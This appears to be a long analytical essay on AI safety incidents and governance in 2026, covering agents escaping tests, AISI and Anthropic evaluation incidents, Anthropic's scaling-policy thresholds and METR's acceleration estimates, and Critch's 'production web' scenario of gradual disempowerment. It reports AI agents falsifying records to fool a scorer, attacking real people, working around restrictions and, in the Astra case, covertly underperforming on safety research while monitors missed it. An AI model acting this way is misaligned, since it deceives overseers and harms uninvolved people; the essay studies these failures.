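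Some agents had already tried to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found at least small falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All of those were experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The effort was also pointless, since OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for what they were trying to hide. A more capable model with a better reason to deceive its supervisors might leave no such traces. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post giving her personal opinion, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

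### Two other cases of agents acting on real targets

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, a similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It too had disabled some safety filters. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no harm.

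The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It started investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI ended the tests, quarantined the systems involved and cut off access to the models the same day. AISI published its account on 4 August.

AISI lists its failure to tell the agents explicitly what they must not do on the internet as a possible cause. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, casts doubt on whether such instructions would fix the problem. When AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, uninvolved person, the model attacked just as often.

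On 9 October, Anthropic published its own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

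In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and sending a tip requires no hacking skill. The case shows that the same kind of lapse with a weak model can still affect strangers, but does much less damage.

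| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic's false tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 8 July | 25 July | July |
| Detection | 19 July | 28 July | About two months to detect and report |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 4 August | October |

AISI was the quickest to notice, but it had an easier job than OpenAI, with 122 runs to watch instead of tens of thousands. OpenAI was the quickest to go public after noticing, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. AISI disclosed an embarrassing failure without that pressure. The false tip took longest to detect, probably because one completed web form looks like ordinary traffic. An alarm for unusual data transfers would probably miss it, so a person or a monitor has to read what the agent was doing.

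As a remedy, Mowshowitz prefers Anthropic's approach of shaping a model's character to OpenAI's approach of correcting particular behaviours. But Anthropic's models took most of the actions at AISI and all of those in Anthropic's own review, so its approach has not solved the problem either. The incidents are too few, and the tests too different, to establish which company's models behave worse.

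### What outside investigators could see

Nearly everything the public knows about the human decisions at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had permission to investigate the agents but not the company. They and OpenAI settled on seven questions about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and the test itself. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation could not assess the quality of the safeguards, of OpenAI's own investigation or of its planned remedies.

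OpenAI was generous within those limits. It invited the three researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered their questions. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they point out a redaction. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

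Their experience also shows how partial access can mislead. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts. Greenblatt wrote in a post that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" after OpenAI supplied a much fuller set (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that this analysis used an estimated $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, and that the investigators warned that relying on Sol could weaken their findings. Sol made mistakes and often sided with the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they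 weren't confident that they would have noticed.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR took no payment beyond the credits, but it needs companies to keep inviting it in. Wijk and colleagues say that not wanting to discourage such invitations affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Jackson and Ford praise OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders, but object that a company with so much at stake could choose its own investigators and decide what they saw.

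METR has asked for more access in future cases. Its proposals, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include searching training data for similar incidents and removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This would help explain why a model misbehaves, but not why staff let it continue. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the kind of access the NTSB has, and suggested making it a legal requirement after serious incidents. After the Uber crash, the NTSB could report in detail on how Uber supervised its operators and managed safety. Nobody outside OpenAI has published comparable findings about who let the test continue on 27 June, or whether any colleague objected.

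An audit can examine an organisation's habits before any damage occurs, whereas investigators usually arrive afterwards. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, finds that safety audits of organisations are uncommon. Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI mostly test models. An auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 could have learned a lot without seeing any transcripts, by asking on-call staff what they would do if they saw agents messaging one another, whom they would tell, and who could stop the run.

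## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misusing a network and had to judge for themselves whether this was serious enough to stop a test. A capability threshold is supposed to settle such questions in advance. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### What counts as meeting it

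Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for the company's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
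- This is also twice the fastest pace that it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- Automated research, as opposed to more staff or more chips, could plausibly account for much of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably speed up even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

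Researchers could become twice as productive without any of this happening. Suppose that writing code is half the work on a project, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project then takes 55 percent as long, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued in a personal post that a rise in code output need not speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree. The distinction matters at Anthropic because Claude already writes a "large majority" of the code in the company's products and research systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

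The July version also excludes a case that earlier wording had left open. If new ideas were getting harder to find, progress might fall to half its old pace without AI, and AI might bring it back up to the old pace. Half of all progress would then depend on AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress would not be accelerating. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI researchers and still be below the threshold. Anthropic wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

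### Who decides and what follows

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. Like Boeing, the company largely certifies itself, although the Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

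When its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. These plans do not include a pause in development. The policy also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, including that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

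Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Both promises apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, which it expects it will often lack. Neither applies in a close race where some developers lack strong safety measures.

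### How the promise to pause changed

The original policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The changelog and Anthropic's notes on each update show how the commitment and the threshold have changed since.

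| Version | Threshold for AI research | Promise about pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None | Pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split into automating entry-level research and dramatic acceleration | Same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
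| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling applies to capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Adds that Anthropic remains free to pause at any time |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excludes AI that merely offsets a slowdown | Same |

Anthropic justified the February rewrite by arguing that one careful company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Armstrong and colleagues describe this race. The argument is serious, but any developer can use it, and if all of them do, nobody stops. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions.

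Barkett and colleagues suggested that a policy change looks like drift if it responds to competitors and makes the rules more permissive. The February rewrite fits that description, although Anthropic said the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. The rewrite also introduced the risk reports, which have given outsiders much more to criticise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing some rather alarming things it could have withheld.

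Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower of the two old thresholds, for automating entry-level research, but that confidently ruling out this capability was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The promise to stop therefore became weaker at about the time when keeping it might have started to hurt the company, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic loosened its promises because it expected to reach that threshold.

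### What the August report left out

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. A commentary of the same name, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before because the models had reached the top of its best tests. Benzinga reported that the public version estimated AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two.

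A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

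In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR regards as an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much, and partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

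If Anthropic had written "roughly two" in August, lawmakers and competitors would have known almost three months earlier that the company might be at its threshold, though its policy would not have required it to stop anything.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's second report of 5 November was based on a much longer study inside Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

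The main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

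METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result may not carry over to messier work. It also reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up over the next year.

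Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are compatible with a steady pace apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR is better known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model fails half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR put it at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year.

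This measure is also nearing its limit. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when the record was 12 hours, explains that the old task set could hardly measure anything longer, because long tasks are expensive to build and check. Anthropic's best tests had the same problem in August. Tests of this kind become less useful as models approach the threshold, which is when a company most needs an answer. The company then has to rely more on forecasts, surveys and the judgement of its own executives.

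### The evidence that nobody outside can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it cautions that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

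The explanation is reasonable. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the details could help everyone else do the same. But withholding them leaves the public to trust METR, which depends on being invited. A similar difficulty arose over Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats the model's arrival as more than eight months of progress in two months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, which would mean they didn't count towards the threshold. It said its interviews with the people involved were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support in public. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without rivals seeing it, provided they kept it confidential.

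### Met on what the company expected

Before METR's reports came out, Anthropic had warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the reports, it filed another amendment saying that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before this amendment, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the two statements and points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

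METR's measurements could not have settled the question, because their confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of double. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and a fifth of that increase had other causes, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. The actual pace is then only 1.6 times that, well short of double. Ajeya Cotra of METR, however, read the same report and policy and thought that the threshold had already been crossed.

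Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", lets it act before the evidence is conclusive, which is the purpose of an early warning. It also gives executives much discretion. A less candid company with the same data could have said that it expected somewhat less than double, and outsiders could not have proved it wrong. The prospectus may have encouraged candour, since investors can sue over important facts that a company leaves out, whereas the safety policy is voluntary.

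By its own account, Anthropic had met the threshold even though none of its models had crossed it. Its promise to match careful competitors covers only "highly capable" models, which are those it judges to have crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the announcement brought that promise into force. The measurement, the decision and the consequences all depended largely on interpretation.

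### When AI does the safety work

The most serious difficulty for anyone who puts social processes first is that a chain of human choices protects people only while humans are making the choices. At a company where AI writes most of the code, runs experiments and analyses the results, an employee may still approve each step, but the approval offers little protection if the employee can't tell good work from bad. Anthropic warns in its policy that, at the threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind the risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

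OpenAI provided an example on 4 November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some kinds of safety research. To test this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the capability framing. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

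The drop went along with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of those doubts were understandable, since safety researchers sometimes have to build the dangerous behaviour they want to study, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The model instead appeared to be helping, which is worrying. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

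OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to hand most of its work to an automated researcher. If the gap held across such a programme, safety researchers would need 1.6 times as many attempts to get the same results, while capabilities research continued at full speed. An outsider who measured the safety budget in computing power would not notice the difference. That is a lot to infer from one model and one set of coding tasks, and the gap might be easy to train away. But this kind of failure is new, because the model doing the safety research gave no warning, whereas Thiokol's engineers objected openly.

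OpenAI had found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, so this is not simply a case of a worse model. A company that tracked only violations of those restrictions would have concluded that it could safely delegate more.

### Less time, and the choice to delegate

Faster progress makes capability more important even if nobody behaves any worse. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between one of Anthropic's risk reports and the next. If a law took two years to pass, AI would make four years of progress at the old pace in that time. Carlsmith noted that there would also be less time to correct early failures. In the formula P(E) = P(K) × P(E | K), acceleration makes K happen sooner and probably raises P(E | K), because inspectors, courts and safety teams don't speed up as the models do.

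But the acceleration is largely the result of a human choice. If METR's guess about the causes is right, Anthropic could bring its pace down from 1.9 to about 1.2 times the old one by no longer using AI in its research. Or it could keep people on the work where an unnoticed failure would do the most damage, and accept a smaller slowdown. A company with such models does not have to let them assess their successors, and Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it likes.

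The incentives favor delegating more. Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone, though it will let outside evaluators in. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Under those conditions, a decision to delegate less would have to come from several companies together or from a government.

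It would also be easier to make now than later. OpenAI could measure Astra's underperformance because the tasks could be graded and because it could give the same model the same work under a different description. Much safety research has no answer key, so a company that hands it to AI needs people who could have done it themselves. The company has less reason to train and keep those people once AI is doing the work.

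## Catastrophe without a single dangerous deployment: Critch's production web

Dependence on AI could spread from safety research to management, manufacturing and government. Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined where this could lead in his 31 March 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "multipolar" world has many AI-enabled powers instead of one. In his main story, the "production web", humanity dies out even though each company's decision to use more AI looks sensible at the time.

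### How the web forms

The story begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

Automated companies then start to prefer trading with one another because they close deals faster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells this step with an automated steel maker that needs iron ore. Automated suppliers answer in seconds and human suppliers in hours, so within months the steel maker buys only from automated ones. Human managers try to check the orders, but the system places hundreds while they review the first batch. A chief executive who insists on approving major decisions loses deals to faster rivals, and her shareholders revolt.

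In Critch's story, companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can supply all their own needs, and within a few years most of them have replaced their entire workforce, giving the workers very generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so it is hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. The companies also stop using ordinary banks, which leaves regulators with no payment records to examine.

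People eventually agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Production gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

For Critch's production web to arise, AI and robots have to be capable enough to run mines, power stations and factories without human help, since weaker systems would leave companies dependent on workers who could strike. But no system has to escape from a test or plan a takeover.

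### Processes that outlast the people in them

Critch retells the story with different details, but everyone dies in every version. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency are covering the Earth with factories by the second year.

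Critch calls the common element a "robust agent-agnostic process". Such a process tends to continue despite interference, and it doesn't much matter who does which job. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, says that in such cases market roles, monopolies, unions and regulation explain the outcome better than the conduct of particular companies.

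In the production web, competition keeps the process going by rewarding faster producers and eliminating slower ones. Critch thinks the remedy probably has to include both building systems that strongly prefer not to harm humanity and reducing competitive pressure through better ways to cooperate. But he expected technology companies to work hard on making AI do what they wanted anyway, whereas few technical researchers who worried about extinction were studying how large numbers of AI systems and their owners could reach agreements. He concluded that an additional researcher would do more good working on cooperation. He also thinks some of these processes protect people, citing high-reliability organisations such as those the Berkeley group studied.

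### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already argued that analysts paid too much attention to the last step before a harm. Analysts usually classified a risk as an accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways, or misuse, where a person uses it unethically. They added structural risk, which comes from the way a technology and its competitive surroundings shape people's choices. Their example is a disputed theory about the First World War, which holds that railway timetables were so interlocked that governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On this theory, the timetables pushed even defensive governments towards war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

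An apparent accident can also have structural causes. In discussing the Uber crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats Critch's concept as essentially the same idea as structural risk. In both, changing one person's or company's behaviour may leave the risk almost unchanged. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of 100 companies has a 90 percent chance of automating completely, and that a self-sufficient web forms if at least 50 do. The web is then almost certain to form. One company's refusal matters only if exactly 49 of the other 99 automate, which almost never happens. But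 if weaker competition lowers every company's chance to 40 percent, the web forms only about 3 percent of the time.

The production web is hard to explain by looking for a chain of choices. Changing any one decision would not have prevented the harm, so an investigator who tested the decisions one at a time would wrongly conclude that none mattered. Looking for a dangerous deployment also fails, because no single company's use of management software can cause serious harm by itself.

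### Why institutions might stop serving people

Critch's story barely explains why governments and voters would fail to intervene. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. AI could end that dependence on human work and weaken the influence people have through voting, protest and buying.

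In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People earn money by working, and companies make what they want to buy. If AI does the work, wages no longer connect production to what people need. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably from investments or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

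Culture has had a similar protection, because ideas needed human followers and an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could preserve a harmful one. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, which became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it easily. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because machines could reproduce it.

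States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI could reduce this dependence for many more governments, and also give them police and soldiers that never refuse an order.

When one institution tries to correct another, it can create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs them. If it restricts harmful AI content, it gains more control over what people hear. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions won't be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

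They say this could plausibly end in extinction, but their main concern is permanent loss of influence. Critch is more definite. In a 2024 post that they quote, he gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely starting in the 2030s. In 2021 he had put a similar scenario at 10 percent or more this century. He did not break either estimate into probabilities for separate steps, so it is hard to know which part of the argument would have to be wrong for the estimate to be much lower.

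### Why wouldn't the owners stop it?

Paul Christiano raised the main objection in the discussion of Critch's post. If every automated company really served its shareholders, he argued, it would have no reason to maximise production and never pay them. Its AI chief executive could explain to the board where things were heading, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano said that a system that behaves well only while people can check on it is misaligned, and that preventing this is a central purpose of alignment research. He therefore reads the production web as a story about misalignment, and thinks the easiest remedy is to fix the misalignment.

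He also doubted that competition would quickly eliminate owners who cared about human welfare. He estimated that someone who saved 95 percent of their income, in an economy where the average was 99 percent, would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, that person would lose only about 31 percent of their share and become almost 7,000 times richer. Someone who saved only half their income would lose 99 percent of their share but still become about 100 times richer.

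Whether that person survives depends on prices. If land and energy became 1,000 times as expensive, being 100 times richer wouldn't be enough. The worse outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* could therefore occur even if nobody stole anything. The calculation also assumes that courts and governments continue to protect people's property.

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model, added that governments would intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, of a world total of over $130 trillion. He argued that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were about to die, and he thought there were few enough leading powers to reach an agreement. Shulman accepted that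 this could change if AI let small companies and countries match the largest powers.

### Critch's reply

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an AI chief executive that regularly meets its board to check what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI, which follows its instructions throughout, may warn that its decisions will then match the members' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Boards at other companies do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law can make agreement harder.

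Small departures from what people want could add up. Critch pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic applies only if each loss compounds the last and nobody corrects any of them, and Christiano's well-aligned systems would help correct them.

Anthropic made a real decision of this kind in February 2026, when it weakened its promise to pause because rivals might carry on. Its executives understood the danger, so understanding doesn't guarantee restraint. But they were weighing an uncertain future risk, and owners who could see the oxygen running out would have a much stronger reason to cooperate.

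The two sides were closer than they first appeared. Critch agreed that the boards' failure to reach a bargain was central to his story. Shulman agreed that competition was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. If AI reliably did what its owners wanted, extinction by this route would be unlikely, because the final stages would kill the owners too. If AI doesn't reliably do this, competition helps determine how much misalignment companies accept, so Critch's concern remains even if Christiano is right about the cause.

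### New arguments about ownership and control

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) develops the objection further. He thinks the convincing versions of the theory either depend on misalignment or leave a few people with nearly all the power. Even without wages, he argues, people would own capital that AI invested for them, and they could tax whatever AI systems earned. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and truthful AI could help them cooperate. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite successful alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

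Kulveit replied that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, not the people who nominally run it. He noted that British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, although the king long ago lost control of how it is spent. Another participant objected that English kings lost their power through rebellions and, in one case, an execution. Both points seem right. Formal ownership can outlast real control, but the British example doesn't show that owners would give up control peacefully.

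Whether owners can keep control also depends on how much alignment slows them down. Ryan Greenblatt, later one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, gave an example in which company A wants only its AI's descendants to have power, while company B wants its people to stay in charge. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the leader takes everything. If alignment takes no extra time, B wins half the time. If alignment takes B a month and has an even chance of success, B wins the race a third of the time, and its people stay in charge in only one case in six. Greenblatt regarded this as a failure of alignment and not as gradual disempowerment, but the example shows that a fairly short delay can greatly reduce a company's chances in a close race.

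Davidson also looked for the strongest case for the theory, assuming the alignment problem is solved. Companies might avoid selling truthful AI because it made them look bad, and governments might prefer systems that justified whatever they were doing. Nobody would then hear the warnings on which Shulman's argument depends, even though engineers knew how to build an honest adviser. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a small precedent, since OpenAI trained it partly on users' approval. Davidson found this case stronger than he had expected, but he still thought the scenario fairly unlikely because companies would have good reasons to want honest models for their own use.

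### Economic models of automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models one reason companies might automate more than is in their own interests. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then has less to spend, and all the companies share the resulting loss of sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing a worker saves a company $30,000 and costs its industry $40,000 in lost profits. A company with no competitors would lose $10,000 overall, so it would keep the worker. One of ten equal companies would bear only $4,000 of the loss, so it would gain $26,000. If all ten replace a worker, each ends up $10,000 worse off.

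In the model, the problem is worst in industries with many companies that use the most capable AI. This supports Critch's claim that owners can see a loss coming and be unable to prevent it alone. It also gives some support to Davidson, because a few dominant companies would have more reason to hold back. But the model has only one sector, one period and identical companies, and it concerns lost income, a much smaller harm than extinction.

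Davidson also expected gradual disempowerment to leave people time to understand the problem and respond. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model from November, suggests that whether they have this time depends on how companies combine people and machines. If people and machines work together in the same companies, people's share of the work can decline steadily as AI improves. But if every company is either all human or all machine, a small improvement that makes the machine companies cheaper can eliminate all the human ones at once.

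*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that mixed teams of people and AIs will come first. These teams might outcompete people working alone even if their output reflected human values less well. People would still be present at that stage, so counting jobs could fail to reveal their loss of influence.

### Resistance and dependence

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out how people would react. He points out that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it. A belief can have large effects before anyone knows whether it is true, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure.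 In the same way, he argues, expecting very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before such AI exists.

This makes the smooth decline in Critch's main story less plausible, though an upheaval wouldn't necessarily leave people safer. Resistance is also most useful while people can still do without the systems they want to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how that ability could disappear as people lose the skills they would need to take back control and countries can no longer remove AI from their armed forces without endangering their security. People could surrender authority without intending to, because each step avoids an immediate disadvantage.

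If a catastrophe happened this way, better safety culture at AI developers might not prevent it, because every model could pass its tests and every customer could use it responsibly. Participants in the debate would have to examine how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people in charge, and how difficult it would be to reverse the dependence. These are still questions about social processes, but answering them requires looking well beyond the companies that build AI.

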